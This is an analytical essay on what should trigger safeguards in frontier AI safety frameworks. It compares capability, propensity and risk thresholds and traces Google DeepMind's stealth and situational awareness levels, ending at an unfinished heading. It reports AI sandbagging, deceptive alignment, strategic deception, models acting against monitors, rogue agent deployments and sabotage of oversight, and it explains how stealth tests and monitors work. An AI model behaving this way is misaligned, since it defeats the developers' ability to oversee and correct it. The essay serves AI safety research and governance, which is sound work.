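# What should trigger safeguards against misaligned AI: capability, propensity and risk thresholds

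## How triggers for AI safeguards work

Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, have published documents promising stronger precautions as their models become more dangerous. These documents are usually called frontier AI safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write a framework. Twelve had published one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

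A framework's triggers are conditions, set in advance, that oblige the developer to act when they are met. The developer may have to assess a model more closely, add safeguards, restrict its use, or stop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise of this form an "if-then commitment". In its example, *if* a model turns out to be able to give novices meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, *then* the developer will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time.

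Two of the three dangers that the frameworks cover most often, biological weapons and cyberattacks, involve people misusing a model. It is less clear what condition should require a developer to act when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour.

Developers have practical reasons to set the trigger condition early. Safeguards against severe harm can take a long time to build, as the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Without a threshold set beforehand, decisions about safety tend to become ad hoc. A developer that waits for test results before deciding what they mean will have to decide under pressure from a launch date and close competitors. A written condition also lets outsiders check whether the company has kept to it.

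A drawback of triggers is that developers must describe dangers they have not yet seen. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A trigger partly resolves this dilemma by letting the developer delay a safeguard while deciding now which evidence will require it.

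### One trigger from start to finish

The best-developed case is probably help with a biological weapon. It starts with a threat model, an account of a plausible path from the AI system to a catastrophe. In this case, someone with basic scientific training wants to make and release a dangerous pathogen but lacks expertise, laboratory skill, equipment and regulated materials. A model could supply part of the expertise by explaining procedures and diagnosing failed experiments, but it can't provide the equipment. The question is then whether the model's help would get a novice past barriers that would otherwise have stopped him.

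The developer then turns that question into a threshold. A model meets OpenAI's threshold, which METR reproduces, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could have managed without the model, and OpenAI fixes the comparison at the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and existing tools. Under OpenAI's baseline, help counts even if rival chatbots already give it. If the baseline is instead updated as new tools are released, each new model might add only a little, even if the help available from all tools has grown a great deal over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats this inconsistency between baselines as one of the field's unsolved problems.

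The next step is to test the model. The easiest tests to run are sets of questions. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, which is striking but concerns knowledge rather than weapons. An uplift study gets closer to the threshold by comparing how well people do a task with the model and with, say, only the internet. Researchers can't lawfully have volunteers build a pathogen, so they often substitute harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. One study found that models without safeguards gave substantial assistance on proxy tasks for acquiring a bioweapon, but earlier studies, with small and possibly unrepresentative groups of participants, mostly found small effects or none.

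Developers have had to decide whether to apply safeguards without conclusive evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its tests had not shown definitively that the model had reached the threshold for stricter protections, but the company applied them because it could not rule out that further testing would show this. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, calling the step precautionary. Although the stated trigger was that a model had a capability, the trigger in practice was closer to the developer no longer being able to show that the model lacked it.

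Developers then apply safeguards. Filters on the model's inputs and outputs block requests related to weapons. Tighter security protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters. Once the safeguards are in place, developers commonly estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains, or write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

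No step in this sequence required anyone to ask what the model itself was disposed to do, because the intent to cause harm came from the would-be attacker.

### Being able and being inclined

A bookkeeper at a small firm may know the accounts well enough to move money without the owner noticing. A bookkeeping exam would show that she has this knowledge, but it wouldn't show whether she would ever use it that way.

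Researchers who measure AI systems distinguish a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or how often and in which circumstances it behaves in a given way when it is able to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behaviour". It gives the example of a system with high communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest. The paper also found that predictions of how systems would perform improved when they included propensities along with capabilities. A model's "inclinations" can be shorthand for a pattern in what it does, without implying that it has feelings or wishes.

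Just as the bookkeeper can do little harm without a login to the firm's bank account, an AI model can do little harm without access, meaning the tools, permissions and trust that people give it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, from its authorisation to take particular actions, such as spending money. They also consider how critical the surrounding systems are. A model that can create new computing resources in a data centre has opportunities to cause harm that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same weights.

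Misalignment is a model's tendency to use its abilities against the intentions of its developers or users. It can arise in training without any malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could navigate well but had learned the wrong goal. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more correct.

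Deceptive alignment is a worrying form of misalignment in which a model hides that it is misaligned by behaving well when it believes it is being watched or tested. If a model did this, its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Loss of control is an outcome, while misalignment is a property of a model, and either can occur without the other. A person could deliberately instruct an obedient model to disable its overseers, and safeguards may contain a misaligned model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides companies in complying with the EU's AI Act, describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Code's wording is more useful for designing triggers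 because it can cover a brief, local loss of control, which a developer would want to respond to long before anything irreversible happens.

### Four factors in the chance of harm

Bengio and colleagues name three things that would have to come together for people to lose control of an AI system: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. Adding the safeguards that stand in the way gives a rough formula for the chance of harm over some period of use:

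chance of harm = P(able) × P(inclined, given able) × P(has the opportunity, given both) × P(safeguards fail, given all three)

Here P stands for probability. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, which causes most of the difficulty. For illustration, suppose a developer estimates a 90% chance that a model can sabotage the software that monitors it, a 5% chance that it is inclined to, a 50% chance that it will have the opportunity, and a 10% chance that the safeguards will miss an attempt. The product is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00225, or about 1 in 440. But the 10% figure may have come from tests with clumsy attempts, in which case it applies only to a less dangerous model. If a model both able and inclined to sabotage the monitoring would get past the safeguards 60% of the time, the product is 0.0135, or about 1 in 74.

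The factors also depend on one another in other ways. Greater ability may lead to worse inclinations. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover and exploit unwanted behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. More capable models also tend to be given more access, since there is little point in giving broad permissions to a model that can't use them. And a model's inclinations can distort the measurement of its abilities. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

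The formula also treats ability as all-or-nothing, when it comes in degrees. It leaves out severity, although risk in the ordinary sense combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. And it uses one number for propensity over a whole period of use. A model that misbehaves in one task in a million looks very safe on any single task, but over ten million tasks it will misbehave about ten times. So the formula is best used as a checklist of what a developer has to know, not as a way to calculate a trustworthy percentage.

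The biological example could skip a step because, in cases of misuse, the inclination in the second factor belongs to a user. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems, and a developer can safely assume that a few of them mean harm. The second factor is then close to 1, and the developer can concentrate on the other three. For misalignment, the second factor may be anywhere between 0 and 1.

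The formula also helps sort the candidate triggers, because most of them track only one part of it. The conditions in this table are examples.

| Kind of trigger | A condition of this kind | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Training used more than a set amount of computing power | P(able), at one remove |
| Capability threshold | The model can give a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon | P(able) |
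| Propensity threshold | In tests, the model deceives users more often than a set rate | P(inclined) |
| Access trigger | Staff want to let the model change internal systems without approval | P(has the opportunity) |
| Safeguard test | Filters let through more than a set share of forbidden requests | P(safeguards fail) |
| Incident | A model in use has got around a restriction | Several factors at once, after the fact |
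| Risk threshold | The estimated chance of a stated harm exceeds a set figure | The whole product, together with severity |

A capability threshold is a trigger defined by what a model can do, and a propensity threshold is one defined by a measured rate or sign of unwanted behaviour. Some triggers fit more than one category. A threshold on stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight unnoticed, is framed as a capability threshold, but stealth also helps determine whether the safeguards fail.

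A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. It recommends setting risk thresholds first and deriving capability thresholds from them, because risk thresholds are more principled. For now, it recommends basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk thresholds are harder to evaluate reliably.

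### The prevalence of capability thresholds

Most developers set capability thresholds directly. METR found them in nine of the twelve published frameworks, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The count dates from December 2025, so it does not cover later revisions. It is also slightly generous because it includes xAI, whose threshold for biology and chemistry is that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. That tests the model's refusals more than its knowledge. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers typically don't set explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike the aviation and nuclear power industries.

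The Frontier Model Forum explains the preference for capability thresholds as a compromise. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, since a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one may have none. Risk estimates relate directly to what people care about, but nobody yet knows how to produce good ones for frontier AI. Capabilities are easier to assess than risk and more closely related to danger than computing power is. The Forum also concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system after its release.

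Lawmakers and regulators have followed developers in basing thresholds on capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and lets them choose whether to add propensities or risk estimates.

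## Why capability thresholds fit misalignment poorly

Much of the thinking behind capability thresholds concerns misuse. When the Frontier Model Forum describes thresholds based on outcomes, for instance, it pairs the intolerable outcomes with scenarios in which people misuse a model to bring them about. The case against using capability thresholds for misalignment as well runs like this:

1. A good trigger separates dangerous systems from safe ones.
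2. In misuse, a developer can assume that some of the people using a model mean harm, so the danger rises and falls with what the model is able to do.
3. In misalignment, the harmful inclination has to come from the model, and two equally capable models can differ in it.
4. So a threshold on capability alone does a bad job of separating dangerous systems from safe ones when the danger is misalignment.

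Suppose a developer has two models, A and B, with identical scores on every capability test, the same access and the same safeguards. The developer puts the chance that A is seriously misaligned at 0.1%, and the chance that B is at 10%. Suppose also that a seriously misaligned model with these abilities, in this setting, would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Then:

risk from A = 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

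risk from B = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

Both models cross the same capability threshold, so the developer must apply the same safeguards to both, although B is a hundred times as dangerous. If the developer accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000, A needs no further safeguards, while B needs safeguards that cut its risk fiftyfold. Applying the same safeguards to both would therefore either leave B far too dangerous or burden A with precautions it mostly doesn't need.

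The example assumes that the developer can tell which of A and B is riskier. If it knew only that one of them was, it should put the chance at about 5% for each and treat them alike, as the capability threshold does. So a capability threshold leaves out a large part of the risk, but a developer can do better only if it can measure that part.

### Thresholds as screening tests

A defender of capability thresholds could reply that they were meant to identify models that need closer examination, as a medical screening test does for patients, and not to separate safe models from dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an "enabling capability threshold", which marks abilities that could lead to extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards. A separate threshold for acceptable training or deployment then determines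 whether the developer can go ahead with safeguards in place.

This seems a fair description of how many frameworks work, and it weakens the argument somewhat, since the closer examination might tell A and B apart. But with biological weapons, the developer knows roughly what to examine: how much the model helps novices and how well the filters hold. With misalignment, the developer would have to find out what the model is inclined to do, and a capability score doesn't indicate what evidence would settle that. Once all the leading models are past a threshold, it also no longer helps anyone decide which of them needs the most care.

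### Where the intent comes from

The claim about misuse is only roughly true, since a developer that releases a model to a few dozen vetted companies can't assume that any of its users mean harm. But the argument only requires that two models released in the same way have about the same number of malicious users. If one user in ten million wants to build a weapon, either model would have about 70 such people among 700 million users. Because users' intent is about the same for both models, the difference in risk comes mostly from their capability and safeguards.

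Nothing cancels out in this way with misalignment, because two models that are equally likely to succeed at a harmful action can differ in how often they attempt it. "Intent" is a loose word here, since a model can do harm without planning to. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, covers misaligned actions that raise the risk of serious harm, whether the model aims at that result or causes it as a side effect. Anthropic estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely an attempt is to succeed.

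### Evidence that equally capable models differ

The cleanest test would be to change one model's inclinations, leave its abilities alone and see what happens. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B extra training aimed at reducing three tendencies on which it had scored badly: preserving itself, favouring AI interests over human ones, and telling users what they want to hear. Its average score on five general benchmarks barely changed, from 86.2 to 85.7. But it carried out a harmful task without being caught by a monitor in 25% of 400 simulated cases, down from 32% before the training.

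They also compared 13 models from different developers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to fail in the simulations. Most models were good at recognising their situation, including that they were being monitored, but differed much more in how they responded to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised monitoring well but seldom took concrete steps against it, while Gemini 3 Pro took such steps much more readily.

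*VirtualCrime* (2026) also found that two models from one developer, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, executed each turn of its simulated crimes almost equally well but differed greatly in their tendency to do excessive harm. Interrogating the models afterwards did little to distinguish them, since both often refused to answer when the questioning became more forceful.

These differences are all far smaller than the hundredfold gap between A and B. The extra training cut Qwen's failures by about a fifth. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found misalignment rates from 22% to 98% across ten model variants, a little over a fourfold difference, and those variants also differed in capability. The tests are also artificial. In some of Huang and colleagues' scenarios, the instructions told the model to do the harmful thing, so a failure partly reflected obedience. *Assessing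 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of worrying behaviours and abilities and found none that gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use.

There is decent evidence that equally capable models behave differently in tests, but nobody has shown how much their chances of serious misalignment differ outside those tests. The gap could be much smaller than a hundredfold. It could also be larger, because tests designed to provoke misbehaviour will tend to narrow differences that are wide in ordinary use.

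### When a model plainly lacks the ability

The best defense of capability thresholds is that a model can't cause harm without the ability to do so. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) applies this argument to scheming, in which a misaligned model hides its aims from its overseers. If a model plainly lacks the ability to scheme, the developer doesn't need to know whether it is inclined to.

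The chance of harm is a product of several probabilities, so it can't be larger than any one of them. If there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model can sabotage the software that monitors it, the chance that it does so is at most 1 in 10,000, even if the model would certainly try. Low capability therefore limits the risk, but high capability doesn't imply high risk, because a model that could easily sabotage its monitor may have almost no tendency to do so.

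Anthropic uses this form of the reply, and would consider serious harm from misalignment very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work. The reply also spares developers from investigating the inclinations of every small model they release.

It does depend on the developer being right about what the model can't do. *VirtualCrime* warns against calling a model safer because it scores lower on dangerous tasks, since later training or better supporting software can add the missing ability without changing the propensity. A modestly capable model with very wide access can still do damage, so the developer has to be right about what harm the model could do with the access it actually has.

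The most advanced models may already be too capable for the reply to cover them, at least for smaller harms. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents used inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The reply may hold a little longer for catastrophes. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, has argued that alignment assessments of models at the level of Claude Mythos Preview aren't yet critical, because such models seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case.

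### Does misalignment itself rise with capability?

The two-model example assumes that capability and propensity vary independently. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* disputes this. More capable models get wider access and less supervision, and they are more likely to succeed if they attempt sabotage or escape. But Redwood Research also expects misalignment itself to become more likely. If that is right, a capability threshold also partly tracks propensity.

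Redwood Research's reasoning concerns "egregious" misalignment, in which a model strategically deceives its developers and works against them. Developers have a chance to notice this and train the tendency out if the model works out its deception in readable text, but they may never find out if it can do so in internal computations they can't read. Redwood calls this opaque reasoning and expects it to improve as models get more capable, though it grants that the connection isn't entirely obvious. It also expects more of models' abilities to come from training on long tasks with rewards for results, which it thinks makes misalignment more likely.

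The post roughly estimates that the resulting risk from AIs that speed up AI research and development threefold is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The equivalent chance is about 5% for AIs that speed it up tenfold and about 25% for AIs just able to automate it fully.

These are estimates of total risk, not of the chance that the models are misaligned, so they also reflect wider access and greater power to do damage. A risk is "as bad as" a given chance of a takeover if one would accept that chance in exchange for being rid of the risk. The estimates also assume that the risk is "basically unmitigated", meaning that the company does things that are useful for other reasons but makes no specific effort against hidden egregious misalignment. Redwood Research calls the numbers very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems, such as whether models pass information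 forward internally in a form that people can't read. It expects substantially lower risk if the written reasoning stays legible.

Taken at face value, the estimates rise a hundredfold from the weakest of these AIs to the strongest, which happens to match the gap between A and B. So capability can be a good guide to relative risk when models differ widely in capability, like a helpful research assistant and a system that replaces the whole research staff. It is much less useful for comparing two rival models released in the same month, which are usually the ones a developer or regulator has to tell apart.

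Evidence on whether misalignment rises with capability is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen models scored 18% to 33% higher on misaligned motives when they reasoned step by step. This is consistent with misalignment rising with capability, but these models wrote out their reasoning, and Redwood Research is mainly worried about reasoning that models don't write out. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* compared reasoning models with their standard versions and found less strategic deception in the reasoning models but more open misbehaviour, at a rate of around 80%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale, which would make capability a poor guide to them even if misalignment rose with capability on average.

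Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview much more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, but behaviours related to deception fell by more than half. The company called it the best-aligned model it had released and still judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because people were using a more capable model with more autonomy. Anthropic reports in the system card, the document that describes the model's testing, that reckless actions were unusually rare but tended to have worse consequences when they happened. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes Anthropic's comparison with mountaineering, where experienced guides can put climbers in more danger than novice guides do because people hire them for more dangerous climbs.

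Here, two of the reasons that Redwood Research gives for rising risk seem to have applied without the third. The trend in behaviour also didn't continue smoothly, since Anthropic found its later model Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment tests. This doesn't refute Redwood Research, which is concerned about misalignment that such tests would miss. But it means that a developer can't infer a model's observed behaviour from its capabilities, and that relying on good behaviour alone would have meant missing the increase in risk.

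Redwood Research proposes a more modest use of capability tests, which it calls "trustedness evaluations." These tests check whether a model could plausibly be egregiously misaligned at all, given properties such as its opaque reasoning ability. A model too weak for that to be plausible can serve as a trusted monitor of stronger ones. In principle, developers could also use the tests to decide when to start worrying about misalignment, but Redwood Research now puts less weight on that use because it expects misalignment to become plausible well before most of the danger arrives. It would rather focus the case for costly safeguards on the later stage, when models are very capable and already in heavy use inside AI companies.

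### Which capabilities, and how much of them?

Even a developer that only wants to rule models out has to decide what to test. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, argues that nobody yet knows enough to choose these tests properly for loss of control.

Researchers don't agree on which capabilities matter. The International AI Safety Report lists persuasion and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. The EU's Code of Practice includes items such as resisting changes to one's goals, which describe behaviour more than ability. Even when researchers agree that a capability matters, they can disagree about what it must include. Many worry about autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a system's ability to keep itself running and spread without help, but they disagree about whether the system must be able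 to copy itself to pose a real danger.

The critical level of each capability is also unknown, partly because "loss of control" covers very different outcomes. Stix and colleagues sort them by severity and by how hard they are to stop. In their scheme, an agent that deletes a company's database against instructions is a "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control starts at roughly $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapt from a US government standard for national-level events, and "strict" loss of control means catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. A deviation takes far less ability than strict loss of control, so whoever sets a threshold has to specify which outcome it is meant to prevent.

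Later research suggests that even measuring these capabilities is contentious. Huang and colleagues gave their models an average score of 0.71 out of 1 for situational awareness and considered the capability well established. Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence for it "weakly implausible", because the soundest study found evidence against it and the others couldn't separate self-knowledge from memorised facts. Their review only covers models up to mid-2025, which may explain part of the difference. Still, while researchers disagree about whether models have this ability, they are far from agreeing on how much of it is dangerous.

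Some capabilities are dangerous only in combination. Suppose a developer sets its thresholds at 80 out of 100 for hacking and 80 for hiding from monitors. A model that scores 70 on both crosses neither, though it may be more dangerous than one that scores 85 on hacking and 10 on hiding. Huang and colleagues try to account for combinations by multiplying separate scores for motive, capability and evasion. The product had a correlation of 0.84 with average failure rates in their simulations, but they acknowledge that it does not establish how the three affect one another.

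Stix and colleagues raise the same objections to propensities, so their argument gives no reason to prefer a propensity threshold. They recommend acting on what developers can already control: where people use a system, what tools it has and what it may do with them. Uuk and colleagues instead examined the evidence on capabilities and propensities. They concluded that it makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than how likely the outcome is.

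These gaps matter less when a developer uses a capability threshold to rule out danger from a model. The developer needs to find something that every serious path to harm requires, such as carrying out long technical tasks reliably, and show that the model falls well short of it even with good tools and determined testers. That doesn't require knowing the exact point at which an ability becomes dangerous, or having a complete list of abilities. Once a model no longer falls well short, the developer can't dismiss the danger, and it can't tell from the capability score whether it is dealing with A or with B.

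## Levels for instrumental reasoning and stealth

Google DeepMind has tried to name the abilities that a model would need for any deliberate, undetected sabotage. They are instrumental reasoning (working out which intermediate steps would serve a goal), situational awareness (discovering and using facts about its own deployment setting) and stealth (getting around basic oversight unnoticed). If the bookkeeper did want to take money from her firm, she would likewise have to realise that the yearly audit stood in her way, know what the auditors look at, and keep the theft out of their sight.

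A model that lacked any one of these could still misbehave, but whatever its inclinations, it couldn't deliberately undermine its overseers' control without their noticing. The developer could therefore rule out this danger by showing that just one of the three is missing.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) bases the choice of abilities on work by Phuong and colleagues, who considered three routes to severe harm: sabotage of code, research and decisions. They argued that a model would need only basic situational awareness for these, but would have to be as stealthy as the best humans. Whether a model could cause such harm therefore depends mostly on its stealth. For example, a model may know that it is running inside an AI company and still be unable to hide a flaw from the company's engineers.

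The argument doesn't cover every way of losing control. A model doesn't need stealth to wipe a database in a few seconds, to do harm by mistake, or to act where nobody is watching. Stealth is always relative to some form of oversight, so a threshold for stealth is unclear unless it specifies the oversight it assumes.

### From two levels to one

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built mainly on "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) set two such levels for deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control", whether or not they behave well under observation. It did not say how likely this was.

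A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Version 2.0 defines situational awareness as the "ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting" and stealth as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". At Level 2, these abilities are strong enough that "we cannot detect or rule out the risk" of the model significantly undermining human control, even while monitoring its relevant outputs, including its scratchpads.

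Ordinary oversight may thus fail once a model reaches Level 1, and closer monitoring may fail too once it reaches Level 2. For Level 1, Google DeepMind proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The company had no remedy yet for Level 2 but wrote that it was researching one.

Version 2.0 also included a rule for identifying Level 2 models. The company would deem a model to have reached that level once automated monitoring could no longer pass a "control evaluation", which tests whether safeguards would hold against a model trying to undermine human control.

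Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) kept the wording of both levels but reduced their standing. Google DeepMind now called its approach to misalignment exploratory and "illustrative only". It set no risk acceptance criteria for the levels, so the document did not specify when a model that had reached one would be safe enough to use. The company had previously called chain-of-thought monitoring "an effective mitigation" for Level 1. It now called it "one possible mitigation" and dropped the rule about control evaluations.

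*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that the company would also use its levels for AI research ability to address misalignment. In passing, it described the instrumental reasoning levels as warnings for "when an AI model starts to think deceptively". By definition, though, a model reaches Level 1 when it becomes *able* to deceive well enough, even if it never does so. Someone who relied on the announcement would wrongly conclude that a model at Level 1 had been caught scheming.

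Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced the two levels in April 2026 with a single Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. Its definition is the same as Level 1's, except that "discover" replaces "work out". Tracked levels are a new category, below the critical levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe".

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
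|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold where basic oversight may fail | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Stealth and Situational Awareness level |
| Threshold where monitoring may fail too | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | None |
| Rule for deciding that monitoring has failed | A failed control evaluation | None | None |
| Degree of harm | Severe | Severe | Significant |
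| Standing | Initial approach | Exploratory, for illustration | Part of the regular risk process |

The same abilities thus went from marking severe harm to marking lesser harm. In a note they added in April, Flynn and colleagues wrote that tracked levels help the company spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". It seems odd to class the undermining of human control as a less extreme risk, but the change fits the argument of Phuong and colleagues. If severe harm takes stealth equal to that of the best humans, a model that can get around only basic oversight is some way short of it. The old Level 1 was arguably set too low for the harm it was supposed to mark.

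The framework gives no figures to distinguish significant from severe harm, so it's hard to say how far the level has moved. OpenAI, by comparison, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harm.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind also added a requirement to periodically reassess the remaining misalignment risk once a model reaches this level. The reassessment must take into account high-risk uses inside the company, such as building its security infrastructure or automating AI research. Neither of the earlier levels had a comparable requirement in version 3.0.

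Version 3.1 removed Level 2. Its list of changes includes the merger of misalignment and AI research into one risk domain, but not the removal of a level. Without Level 2, a model that has crossed the remaining threshold could keep getting better at evading its monitors and not meet another threshold for stealth, because the higher levels in the merged domain concern how much a model speeds up or automates AI research.

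How much was lost is debatable. Level 2 came with a promise of research but no safeguards, so reaching it would have required very little of Google DeepMind. The periodic assessments may also consider the company's defences against misaligned models, including whether a monitor had stopped working. But that leaves the matter to the company's own judgement, whereas Level 2 set a point, at least on paper, at which the company would have had to admit that its main safeguard no longer worked.

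### What the tests measure

Version 3.1 does not name any tests for the level. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported using a set of tests that Phuong and colleagues had designed. In the stealth tests, the model has to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. In one of them, it acts as a customer support agent working under rules that slow it down, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To score well, the agent has to understand how the checking works.

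In the situational awareness tests, the model has to reason about itself as an agent running in a particular setting. In one test, the model's own configuration blocks the task, and it can succeed only by noticing the restriction and dealing with it. In the stealth tests, the testers supply the objective, so the results measure ability rather than inclination, and a model that would never break a rule unprompted can still score highly.

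Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests. (The report mentions five stealth tests in one place, but its results list four.) The testers gave the model 50 attempts and supporting software to help it plan and reflect. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached neither of the instrumental reasoning levels, which were still in force.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores for stealth and situational awareness were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models. It did notably better on two of the situational awareness tests and much worse on one of the stealth tests. Over the same period, the number of hard hacking challenges that Google's models could solve rose from 6 of 12 to 11 of 12. So stealth and situational awareness didn't simply rise along with other dangerous abilities, and a developer who had inferred them from hacking skill would have been wrong.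 With so few tests, though, some of these differences may be noise.

The results soon had a practical use. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind's own experts accepted that users might encounter such deception in rare situations, but still judged severe harm very unlikely, on the grounds that the model wasn't capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. They used limited capability to rule out danger from a model whose propensities were known to be imperfect.

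The argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on only fifteen tests. One more success would have raised the model's stealth score from 1 in 4 to 2 in 4. Google DeepMind did not say, when explaining its verdict, how many successes would have meant the model had reached a level, so outsiders can tell that 1 in 4 was low enough but not whether 2 in 4 would have been.

Low scores on these tests are also harder to trust than low scores on, say, a chemistry test. Any model might sandbag, or score low on purpose, but one with excellent situational awareness and stealth is best able to recognise the test and fail it convincingly. We should therefore expect a model to fail a stealth test if it has very little stealth, or if it has a great deal and a reason to hide it.

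Reading a model's reasoning helps to show whether it failed deliberately. A model that did so would probably have to work out how, and that might show in its chain of thought. Google DeepMind applied two automated measures to Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning and found 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's output. It also reported that, with minor exceptions, the rewards in training didn't depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning, apart from penalties for length. That lowers the risk that training taught the model to write innocent-looking reasoning. The check gets weaker as models become able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

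### Gemini 4 Argon

By October 2026, Google DeepMind was less confident. In the executive summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. "Unmitigated" means without the added safeguards.

It is hard to know what this commits Google DeepMind to. A model reaches the level when the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control, and the company can't rule out that Argon is close to that point. The duties in version 3.1 apply to a model that has *reached* the level. The framework also provides for "alert thresholds", which flag that a model may soon reach a level, but only for critical levels, not tracked ones.

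The company reports that it nonetheless added safeguards in response to Argon's greater capabilities, built a platform to monitor agents and respond to what they do, and assessed loss of control and the model's alignment more broadly. This is a good result if the purpose of a trigger is to produce precautions in time. But a written trigger is also meant to let outsiders check, and an outsider reading the summary can't tell whether the trigger fired. Zvi made a related complaint about the report as a whole, that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant.

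He also reports that Argon is much better than earlier Gemini models at recognising when it is being evaluated, and that evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. If the effect is large, counts like those for Gemini 3 Pro will become less trustworthy around the time they start to matter.

### OpenAI's tiers for loss of control

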